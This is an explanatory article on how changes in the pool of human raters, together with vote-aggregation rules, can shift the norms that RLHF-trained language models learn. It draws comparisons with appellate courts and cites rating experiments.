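# Keeping normative judgments consistent when the pool of human raters keeps changing

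## What does it mean for a changing set of raters to judge consistently?

Companies that build AI language models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models write. A rater may pick the better of two answers to a question or score a single answer, and the company then trains its model to write more of what raters preferred. When no test can settle which answer is right, as with how much medical detail to give a stranger, the raters' judgments help set the norms that the model follows. But the pool of raters changes as projects end and companies replace generalists with specialists, so a later model learns from different people's judgments. If the new raters judge similar cases differently, the model's norms can change without anyone having decided to change them. This unintended change is called drift.

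The United States courts of appeals have faced a version of this problem since Congress created them in 1891. They decide most cases in panels of three judges whose membership keeps changing, and researchers have spent decades measuring how much the outcome depends on which judges are on the panel.

### How a verdict reaches a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several raters judged the same output, an aggregation rule, such as majority vote, combines their verdicts into one. Third, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts. The reward model gives each output a score, and a formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one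 output is preferred to the other. It can score any output, even those no person has read. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce more high-scoring outputs. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the rankings.

Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on RLHF, explains that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice between answers before training. The data then no longer distinguishes a rater who was nearly indifferent from one who was certain. Majority voting has a similar effect, since a two-to-one split and a unanimous panel can produce the same label.

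Rater turnover matters largely because developers cannot collect verdicts once and keep reusing them. Lambert explains that comparisons teach a model best when the outputs come from that model or a close relative, so each generation of models needs new comparisons. A typical contract with a data vendor runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the data from them. The pool, meaning everyone the vendor draws raters from during those six weeks, supplies the norms for that round of training.

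### Verdicts, cases and rules

Feedback raters make the judgments. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into harmful or mistaken output, supply many of the cases that raters judge. Policy reviewers write the guidelines, or decide what a guideline means when a rater is unsure.

The effect of turnover depends on the job. New raters may reach a different verdict on a given answer. New red-teamers may change which cases get judged. If they focus on drug doses where their predecessors focused on hate speech, the model can end up stricter on doses even if every rater's standards stay the same. A new policy reviewer may change the rule that everybody else applies, which can alter verdicts even when the raters stay the same. For example, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, it told raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation it told them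 to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The same rater could have approved a frank medical answer under the first instruction and marked it down under the second. This difference does not count as drift because OpenAI decided to change the instruction.

In practice the jobs overlap. The raters for InstructGPT also wrote some of the early prompts. A Chinese-language report on data workers, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026), describes a project where several hundred people wrote questions, then ideal answers, then detailed checklists of what makes an answer ideal. Each person supplied the case, the verdict and part of the rule.

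### Who the raters are and how long they stay

The pool behind InstructGPT is among the best documented, and it was small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data company. It gave candidates a screening test, wrote instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, reports that the test rewarded candidates who agreed with OpenAI's researchers on what was sensitive and which outputs were better. About half of the contractors came from Southeast Asia, and three quarters were under 35. An earlier OpenAI project used 56 contractors, but the five most active supplied around half of the data, according to *WebGPT* (2021). When so few people do so much of the work, losing a handful of them could change the mix of judgments considerably while barely changing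 the headcount.

Rater pools have since grown, and the reported changes to them are abrupt. In September 2025 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, dismissed at least 500 people from its data annotation team, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025). Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 employees from data annotation team* (2025) puts that at about a third of the team. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that the workers lost access to company systems at once, while xAI announced that it would expand its specialist tutors tenfold and was hiring in fields including medicine and finance. For medical questions, this changed the raters' expertise as well as who they were.

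Similarly, Goreja (2025) reports in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* that more than 200 of Google's contracted raters lost their work in August 2025. Their programme had begun in 2023, and the vendor GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 people for it. Google replied that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. A company may therefore not employ the people whose judgments train its model.

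At Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals to produce training data, turnover often happens a whole project at a time. Workers on its Musen project had expected to continue until December 2025, but VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reports sudden pauses, lost hours, and a contractor's complaint that the company had dumped thousands of people. Another worker, whom 科技迷M calls Katya, had been on her project for two days when it was paused, and a few days later a supervisor told the workers that it was over. Mercor soon offered her another project, rating chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Her induction call came 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she began rating that same Sunday evening.

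Vendors remove some raters for not doing the work properly, so a pool that never lost anyone would also keep unreliable raters. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that vendors have removed people for letting AI do their rating. OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, some of whom check the work of others. Cox also spoke to a contractor for several AI companies who admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose.

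OpenAI, Google and xAI publish no turnover figures for their raters, so nobody outside the companies can tell how fast these pools turn over in an ordinary month. Public knowledge of the cuts comes mostly from workers and leaked messages, and one large layoff does not give an annual rate. According to *Decoding Alignment*, OpenAI described its raters for InstructGPT but gave no further information for GPT-4 and the work that followed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Its indicator on data workers covers pay, location and legal protections, but not how long people stay. Datasets often carry timestamps, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that rater identities are not reliably available. An analyst who sees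 verdicts change between March and September may therefore be unable to tell whether the company replaced its raters or the same raters changed their minds.

### Agreement, stability and like treatment

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they still have a headache after one dose of an over-the-counter painkiller, and asks whether it is safe to take a second dose after two hours. One answer gives the usual interval between doses, the daily maximum, and warning signs to watch for. The other gives no numbers and sends the user to a pharmacist. Reasonable raters could prefer either answer, and calling their judgments "consistent" can mean three things.

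Agreement is how often raters who compare the same answers in the same period make the same choice. This is what developers usually measure. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the figure for *WebGPT* was 73%. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so these raters agreed well above chance but still often differed. Agreement is lower on harder tasks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that when the task was to pick the best of four texts, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the raters they had hired only 38% to 46% of the time.

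Judgments are stable if next year's pool, shown the same two answers, would choose the same one. High agreement within a pool is not evidence of stability. All three raters in March might choose the answer with numbers and all three in September might choose the referral to a pharmacist, and a developer who looked only at agreement would see two perfect scores. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, without the screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the original raters did. That figure does not measure how often the two groups agreed with each other.

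Even one person's judgments may change over time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite sixty years of survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. In their analysis of two rating datasets, dropping the raters with the least consistent responses reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They grant that people have firm preferences in many everyday comparisons, where one answer is plainly better. The problem is with value-laden and unfamiliar questions, and the painkiller case is one of these. Testing stability directly requires showing raters the same items more than once, and common preference datasets do not repeat items.

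Like treatment is consistency across different cases. Suppose a second user asks the same question about another painkiller. If raters reward numbers for one drug and a referral for the other, and no difference between the drugs justifies this, they have treated like cases differently, even if they all agree and their verdicts stay the same over time. This kind of consistency is the hardest to measure because someone must first decide which cases are alike. If an overdose of one drug is more dangerous than an overdose of the other, the two verdicts are compatible, and a rater who gave the same verdict on both would be mistaken.

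Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Raters could agree year after year on an answer that misstates the maximum dose. Ghafouri and colleagues point to a less obvious case, in which a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant something else. This rater will appear reliable on every repeat test but will always be judging the wrong quality.

Stability also doesn't require consensus. If 60 of every 100 raters prefer the referral in both March and September, the pool is stable even though its raters disagree. The verdict of a single rater drawn from it is still hard to predict.

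What counts as an error depends on why the developer asked people at all. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters may have. If they extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, a newcomer who departs from the designers' view is wrong. If they give evidence about facts or about what the community thinks, a change in their verdicts could be new information. If they hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public, a later group might be entitled to decide differently.

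### The courts of appeals as a comparison

Each federal court of appeals covers a region called a circuit (one covers a subject area instead) and has many more judges than sit on any one panel. According to Hellman's *"The Law of the Circuit" Revisited* (2008), a panel of three judges, selected at random from those eligible, hears each case, and its published decision binds later panels of the same court unless the Supreme Court or the court's own judges sitting together overrule it. The court's practice of following its own earlier decisions is called horizontal stare decisis, and the larger sitting is called full-court review, or "en banc" rehearing.

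Together these features allow three judges to settle a question for years in a way that most of their colleagues reject. Full-court review can correct this, but it is rare. A majority of the active judges must vote for it, and the rules that Hellman quotes disfavor it except to keep the court's decisions uniform or to settle a question of exceptional importance. It can be fast, as it was in 2003 after a Ninth Circuit panel stopped California from holding its election on whether to recall the governor. The panel ruled on a Monday, and the active judges voted that Friday to rehear the case. The enlarged court heard argument the next Monday and unanimously let the election proceed on Tuesday. The Seventh Circuit also has a simpler procedure, in which a panel that wants to overrule a precedent circulates its draft to all active judges and may go ahead unless a majority calls for a rehearing.

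Hellman cautions that in most appeals the law is plain and any three judges would reach the same result, so which judges are assigned matters only in the other cases. The same is probably true of rating, where the painkiller question is a borderline case among many easy ones.

The comparison has limits, most visibly that federal appellate judges serve for life. Even so, a bench can change quickly. President Carter appointed 15 of the Ninth Circuit's 23 judges within three years, and James Browning, its chief judge at the time, said that a rather conservative court had become a rather liberal one. Precedent carried over from the old bench to the new, but a rating project has no similar check on change unless somebody creates one.

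Judges also deliberate, while most raters label alone, which may explain much of the difference in how often they agree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI's researchers agreed 65% to 80% of the time when they compared summaries separately, depending on difficulty, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but it can also lead one colleague to give way to another, and the percentage doesn't distinguish between these effects.

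A judge who writes an opinion also explains which facts decided the case, so a later panel can follow the decision, narrow it or show why the new case is different. Most raters record only a choice. Their choices persist in the dataset and the reward model, but the next rater has no reason to consult either. A single decision also matters less in rating. One panel's unusual decision can bind a whole circuit, whereas an unusual rater is one of hundreds or thousands, and the greater danger is that many raters change together.

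The National Labor Relations Board may be a closer match for the rating pool in length of tenure. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, though that is still much longer than a six-week rating contract. Stare decisis does not strictly bind them, and over four decades the board repeatedly overturned its own precedents as control passed between appointees of presidents from different parties. Hellman uses the board as an example of the sharp swings in law that could occur in the courts if majorities used full-court review too freely.

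## How can verdicts shift when no rater changes their mind?

A pool of raters, like the National Labor Relations Board, can reverse its verdicts because its members change, even if no member changes their mind. Training converts verdicts into numbers, so we can calculate the size of the shift with simple arithmetic.

### How the mix of raters sets the score

The formula that turns the gap between two scores into a probability comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls it the backbone of reward modeling. If two answers have the scores r₁ and r₂, then

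P(a rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A gap of 0 means raters choose answer 1 half the time, and a gap of 1 means they choose it about 73% of the time. The formula also works backwards. If raters choose answer 1 with probability p, the gap that best fits their verdicts is ln(p / (1 − p)).

According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), p is usually interpreted as the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers answer 1. So p describes the pool, and can change when the pool does.

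A user asks about a second dose of painkiller after two hours. Answer 1 gives the numbers, and answer 2 sends the user to a pharmacist. Suppose, with invented figures, that members of group A prefer answer 1 with probability 0.8 and members of group B with probability 0.3. (The result is the same whether four in five members of group A always choose answer 1 or each member chooses it four times in five.) In March, group A makes up 70% of the pool, so a random rater prefers answer 1 with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the reward gap is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. By September, the company has replaced many of its raters, and group A's share is down to 30%. Although both groups judge exactly as they did in March, the probability is now 0.45 and the gap about −0.20, so the reward model ranks answer 2 above answer 1.

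If *a* is group A's share of the pool, a randomly chosen rater prefers answer 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.5*a*, which equals one half when *a* is 40%. Group A could shrink from 70% of the pool to 41% without changing which answer scores higher, but a further drop to 39% would reverse the ranking.

At exactly 40%, the two answers get equal scores, although neither group considers them equal. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a pool where everybody is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Replacing half of an indifferent pool with more indifferent people changes nothing, but turnover in a split pool can shift the verdict in either direction. *MiCRo* (2025) proposes keeping such groups separate by modeling the pool as a mixture of subpopulations,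 each with its own reward.

The last stage of training, which makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, can magnify the shift. A penalty discourages large changes from the model's starting point. Halpern and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how much weight training gives to the score. Suppose β is 10 and the model initially gave the two answers equally often. It would give the numbers 99.8% of the time after training on the March verdicts, and about 12% of the time after training on the September verdicts. Real training stops short of this ideal, but a 20-point difference among raters can still become a much larger difference in what users see.

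### Majority votes and the luck of the draw

Majority voting, which Halpern and colleagues find in many prominent projects, adds to the shift. If a share p of the pool prefers answer 1 and three random raters judge an item, the probability that at least two prefer answer 1 is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This probability is on the same side of one half as p, but further from it.

| | March pool (70% A) | September pool (30% A) | Difference |
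|---|---|---|---|
| One rater prefers answer 1 | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| Majority of three prefers answer 1 | 72% | 43% | 29 points |
| Majority of eleven prefers answer 1 | 85% | 37% | 48 points |

Whether this is a defect depends on what the raters are for. Coyne argues that a single yes-or-no label is often appropriate when raters stand in for the designers, because disagreement can then count as noise. If the aim is to learn a community's standards, the developer should train on the share of votes, because the 65% is what the developer is trying to measure.

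Verdicts also vary when the pool stays the same, because rotation puts different people on each panel. In March, a panel of three prefers answer 1 with probability 0.72, so two panels drawn separately disagree about 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28). Part of this disagreement comes from each panel's mix of groups. A panel drawn entirely from group A prefers answer 1 about 90% of the time, compared with about 22% for a panel drawn entirely from group B.

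This noise makes a single reversal weak evidence of turnover. A March panel and a September panel disagree about 53% of the time, not far above the 40% for two March panels. Over many items, the noise from rotation averages out and the shift from turnover remains, which is what statistical methods of detection and correction rely on. On 100 items like this one, March panels would nearly always choose answer 1 between 63 and 81 times, and September panels between 33 and 52 times.

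Enlarging panels from three raters to eleven reduces how often two March panels disagree, from 40% of the time to about 25%, but it increases the difference between March and September. A developer who enlarged the panels to make verdicts more predictable would also make the model more sensitive to who is in the pool.

Binding precedent would remove the noise, but it would carry the same risk as in the courts of appeals. The first March panel has a 28% chance of choosing the referral even though its pool leans the other way. If it did, every later panel would have to follow that choice.

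### What a model learns from undated verdicts

Suppose the company merges equal numbers of verdicts from March and September without recording the dates. Raters in the merged data prefer answer 1 with probability 0.55, which gives a gap of about 0.20. A pool split evenly between groups A and B would produce the same result, but the company had no such pool in either month. Answer 1 stays ahead as long as more than a quarter of the verdicts date from March, so the company could keep training new models on the old norm for months after it finishes replacing its raters.

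Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define hidden context as anything that influences a verdict but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was or when the comparison took place. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less to everyone. If the company later recruited more low-income customers as raters, the advice could change even though no family's needs had changed.

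Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, tested what happens when preferences change partway through a dataset. They labeled one set of comparisons with two automated scorers, one up to a set date and the other afterwards. Standard training treated conflicts between the scorers' labels as random error. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, the model mainly learned the old preferences, because they supplied most of the data. It was up to 20 points less accurate on current preferences than a model trained with less weight on older comparisons. In another test using survey answers from different countries, adding the date to each prompt made little difference. The changes in both tests were simulated and did not involve replacing real raters. Giving recent data more weight also assumes that the newest judgments are the ones to follow, which is doubtful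 if the rater pool changed only because a contract ended.

### One set of opinions, two verdicts

A verdict can also change when the pool, the panel and every opinion stay the same, if the organization changes how it counts votes. Suppose a guideline prohibits a medical answer that both recommends a specific dose and omits a necessary warning, and three reviewers judge one answer.

| | Recommends a specific dose? | Omits a necessary warning? | Violation? |
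|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer Y | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer Z | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each condition and then applies the guideline, it finds a violation. If it votes directly on whether there was a violation, it decides two to one that there was none. Every reviewer has applied the guideline correctly. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call this the doctrinal paradox in *The Many as One*. In their example, three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it.

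Across many cases, a change in how panels vote could look just like a change in standards. Suppose a rule is violated only when two conditions are both met, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each condition met, independently of the other condition and the other reviewers. Panels of three will find a violation in about 42% of cases if they vote on each condition separately, but in only about 30% if they vote on the overall verdict. Voting on the conditions can only make results stricter when a rule requires both, and can only make them more lenient when either is enough. A vendor that replaced an overall verdict with a checklist could therefore shift results in opposite directions for different rules, even with the same reviewers.

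No way of counting votes removes the problem entirely. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) describes a theorem that List proved with the philosopher Philip Pettit. It shows that no method can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any combination of individually consistent opinions, gives every person equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. Voting only on the conditions, or only on the outcome, avoids contradictions by treating some questions differently from others.

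List proves that majority voting is consistent when the reviewers can stand in a row such that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of reviewers, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every question. X, Y and Z cannot form such a row. Y and Z reject a violation for opposite reasons, so X would have to stand between them, but X is also the only one who finds a violation and so would have to stand at one end.

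Which method is better depends partly on whether the panel is expressing preferences or judgments. Kornhauser and Sager distinguish preferences, on which each person has the final say, from judgments, which can be right or wrong by an outside standard. Three friends choosing a restaurant can count votes without asking why each of them prefers one place to another. Rating which of two jokes is funnier is similar. Deciding whether an answer breaks a rule calls for a judgment, so there is a stronger case for counting the raters' reasons. Pettit holds that the reasons should prevail, because a group that imposes a decision on people should be able to justify it from principles the group has accepted. Kornhauser and Sager dispute that this holds for group decisions in general.

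For courts, *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) recommends a "metavote", in which the judges discuss and vote on which method to use. This makes the choice visible, but if each new panel holds its own metavote, the method will vary with the panel's composition. An organization that wants like cases treated alike would need to choose one method for all panels.

### Three options and the order of cases

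So far the raters have had two possible verdicts. With three, majorities can contradict one another even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a user asks a risky question and the model can refuse, answer with a warning, or answer without one. The pool contains three equal groups of raters.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer |
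| Moderate | Answer with a warning | Answer | Refuse |
| All-or-nothing | Answer | Refuse | Answer with a warning |

The all-or-nothing raters think that information is either fit to give or not, and that adding a warning avoids the decision. Two thirds of the pool prefer refusing over answering with a warning, two thirds prefer answering with a warning over answering without one, and two thirds prefer answering without a warning over refusing. Whichever option the developer chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

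No scores can reproduce this cycle, since refusing would need a higher score than the warning, the warning a higher score than the plain answer, and the plain answer a higher score than refusing. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle. The Bradley–Terry formula instead ranks options by how often they win against the alternatives, on average. Each option here wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, an average of one half, so all three get the same score, as they would if the raters had no preferences. Under the ideal training rule above, equal scores leave the model's starting probabilities unchanged, so it behaves as it did before any of these raters were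 consulted.

A small change in the pool breaks this tie. If the cautious group grows to 40% and the others shrink to 30% each, refusing scores highest, even though 60% of the pool prefers the plain answer to a refusal. If the all-or-nothing group grows to 40% instead, the plain answer scores highest.

The scores can change even if the pool of raters doesn't. Suppose the model writes the warned answer in two nearly identical versions, and raters compare every pair equally often. Refusing is now compared with two answers it usually beats and one it usually loses to. It wins 56% of its comparisons, while each warned version wins 50% and the plain answer wins 44%. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to produce many variants of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how often each idea appears among the drafts.

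Some newer methods let the model choose among answers at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that when majority preferences form a cycle, giving each option an equal chance would reflect those preferences better than favoring one option. This respects the disagreement, but if two users ask the same question, one could be refused and the other given a full answer by chance, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants like cases treated alike.

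Following precedent would end the cycling, but it would make the outcome depend on the order of cases. Suppose that later panels may not return to an option once a panel has rejected it, and that each panel votes as the whole pool would. If the first case compares refusing with the plain answer, the plain answer wins, then loses to the warning when a later case introduces it, and the warning becomes the rule. If the first case compares the warning with the plain answer, the warning wins and then loses to refusing. If it compares refusing with the warning, refusing wins and then loses to the plain answer. The option introduced last always wins, so the same raters with the same opinions could end up with any of the three rules.

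In *Ways of Criticizing the Court* (1982), Frank Easterbrook makes this argument about the Supreme Court and also shows how the order of cases can matter when a court tries to treat two issues alike. In his example, three justices believe that a constitutional right of privacy protects both abortion and private sexual conduct. Three believe that it protects neither. The last three would weigh each issue separately and protect only abortion. If the abortion case comes first, the Court protects abortion by six votes to three, and the six justices who see no difference between the issues then extend the protection to sexual conduct. If the sexual conduct case comes first, the Court rejects the claim by six to three, and the six who see no difference then reject the abortion claim too.

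Raters who foresee the order of the cases may also vote against their own opinions. In the riskier version of the painkiller example, the all-or-nothing raters end up with their last choice, the warning, if the plain answer first beats refusing and then loses to the warning. By voting to refuse in the first case, they can make refusing the final rule instead. This requires knowing how others will vote, which is easier for members of a standing panel than for raters who work alone. But Siththaranjan and colleagues find that ordinary reward modeling can also give raters an incentive to misreport their preferences.

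Easterbrook concludes that courts should relax or abandon precedent when three or more positions compete, and accept some inconsistency as a result. When only two positions are tenable, the argument doesn't apply, and Easterbrook agrees that precedent protects settled expectations from changes in the Court's membership.

This problem also doesn't arise every time there are three options. If the all-or-nothing raters preferred a warning to a refusal, all three groups would rank the options along one line from caution to openness. The warning would then beat both alternatives, whatever order the cases came in. It is unclear how often real pools contain cycles. Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of randomly generated mixes of opinion over three answers produce one, and that under their assumptions a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of answers grows. Raters who share a guideline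 and a culture are not a random mix, so the risk is greatest where a substantial group thinks the compromise is worse than either extreme.

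## What do experiments show about who rates and what a model learns?

In the painkiller example, groups A and B differed by 50 percentage points. Researchers who compare real groups, such as women and men or liberals and conservatives, find much smaller gaps between the groups and a lot of disagreement within each one. A company that recruits raters by demographic group therefore has weak control over the views in its pool.

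### How groups rated the same answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied how the makeup of a rater pool affects the ratings and what a model learns from them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person read five exchanges between a user and a chatbot and rated every answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, emotional awareness, and sensitivity and openness. This produced 27,375 ratings.

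All the exchanges concerned gender, and some of the prompts were crude, such as one about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a small model without safety training, so that participants would see both good and bad answers. Each participant's five exchanges came from the same set of 1,761, so a difference between groups should reflect the raters rather than the topics.

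The table lists the statistically significant differences after adjustment for the raters' other characteristics. The odds of a "yes" are its probability divided by the probability of a "no". An odds ratio of 0.82 means one group's odds are 82% of the other's. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if exactly half of the comparison group thought the description fit an answer.

| Raters compared | Description of the answer | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if half of the comparison group does |
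|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black raters, compared with White raters | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 61% |
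| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

The 18% in the first row is a reduction in the odds, though Ali and colleagues describe it as men rating answers 18% less toxic than women did. If half of women called an answer toxic, about 45% of men would.

The researchers tested 70 differences, including these seven. All seven were significant at about the 1% level. Chance alone would produce roughly one such result in 70 tests, so the groups do seem to differ. But most of the comparisons found no significant difference. Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly on toxicity, nor did Black and White raters, and raters in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings.

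People in the same group also often disagreed. Across the whole pool, raters gave different scores to the same answer in 85% of exchanges. Within groups, the researchers measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, and was 0.38 for both women and men. Knowing that a rater is a woman therefore reveals little about how she will judge a particular answer.

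### What the models learned from each group

Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train separate versions of seven small models, each version on one group's feedback. The groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the trained versions' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as present or absent.

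Models that learned from women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those that learned from men's. Models scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness when they learned from liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and 0.046 higher when they learned from White raters' feedback rather than Black raters'. These pooled effects are between three and five points on a 100-point scale. They were specific to the quality that people had rated. For example, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made no detectable difference to emotional awareness.

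Conservative and Black raters found more emotional awareness in the original answers, yet the models that learned from their ratings showed less. One possible explanation is that these raters were more lenient. If a rater already accepts an answer as emotionally aware, the rating does less to change how the model answers.

The automated judge may also have contributed. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared the judgments of 23 openly available models with those of 971 people on how offensive, polite or intimate various texts were. When the models were not told whose perspective to take, their judgments were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. If GPT-4o-mini has a similar leaning, it could favor a model that learned from White raters. Ali and colleagues had two human experts check 50 responses and found 85% agreement with the automated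 scores. This is evidence against large errors, but a check of this size could easily miss a bias of five points.

Turnover would probably have a smaller effect than these figures, because the experiment compares pools that each contain only one group. If women's share of a pool rose from 30% to 70% and the effect on the model were proportional, toxicity would fall by 0.4 × 0.035, or 0.014. By comparison, training on everybody's toxicity ratings reduced it by 0.242, so men's and women's ratings largely moved the models in the same direction. The proportional estimate could still be too low for borderline questions, where a small shift in the pool can change which answer scores higher.

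### Aggregation rules and rating scales

The same experiment tested different methods of turning the ratings into training data. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity, compared with the models before training.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | −0.229 |
| Keep every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
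| Keep every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Use the most common rating (majority vote) | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, which is over twice the gap between women's and men's feedback. Using a five-point scale reduced it by 0.044 more than using a two-point scale, only slightly more than the gender gap. The political and ethnic gaps are harder to compare with these figures because they concern emotional awareness, which the judge scored differently. The training algorithm also mattered. When the researchers trained models on both qualities at once, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by only 0.020.

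Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information that majority voting discards. Part of the advantage of keeping every rating may come from having more data. That approach preserves 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority voting leaves one label for each of 1,761 exchanges and requiring full agreement leaves only about 260. But averaging also leaves one label per exchange and did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data is probably not the whole explanation.

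Another likely reason is that majority voting suits this design badly. On average, about three people rated each exchange, choosing from five options. Three raters can easily give three different scores, and the researchers broke ties at random, so "majority vote" must often have meant picking one person's score. That would explain why it did barely better than using the first rater alone. Averaging handles such splits more sensibly, since "disagree", "neutral" and "agree" average to "neutral". The result is weaker evidence against majority voting on yes-or-no questions, where three raters always produce a majority.

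A larger drop in toxicity also doesn't guarantee a closer match to what the raters wanted, because some communities might tolerate more rudeness than the least toxic model produces. A developer trying to reproduce a community's standards would need to check whether the community accepts the model's answers.

It is uncertain how far these figures apply to commercial systems. The models were small by current standards, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their makers had removed or omitted safety training. A model that already has firm norms might respond differently to a few thousand ratings. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison with White raters used at most 690 ratings from each group. Conservatives and older people were also underrepresented. Prompts about religion or drugs might divide people along different lines than prompts about gender do.

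### Whether quotas can replace a mix of views

Holding each demographic group's share of the rater pool constant, for example by replacing a departing conservative woman with another conservative woman, may not keep a company's norms steady. This would work if groups had distinct and settled views, but agreement within groups is low, and other studies find even less connection between demographics and judgments.

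In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 raters to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten raters for each. The dilemmas tested attitudes to empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and emotional control. In one dilemma, a manager who is terrified of layoffs must decide whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Raters supported these traits at consistent rates across age, gender and nationality, although most came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

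This is compatible with the results of Ali and colleagues, who also found that age, gender and country made no significant difference to ratings of emotional awareness. They found only political and ethnic differences in those ratings.

Two groups of raters with the same average rating aren't necessarily interchangeable, because they can still have different patterns of opinion. In an example from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a Reddit comment about abortion laws, and the two groups' averages were identical. But the men's ratings all fell on two neighboring points of the scale, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. The example illustrates the problem, though eight people are too few to establish a difference between women and men.

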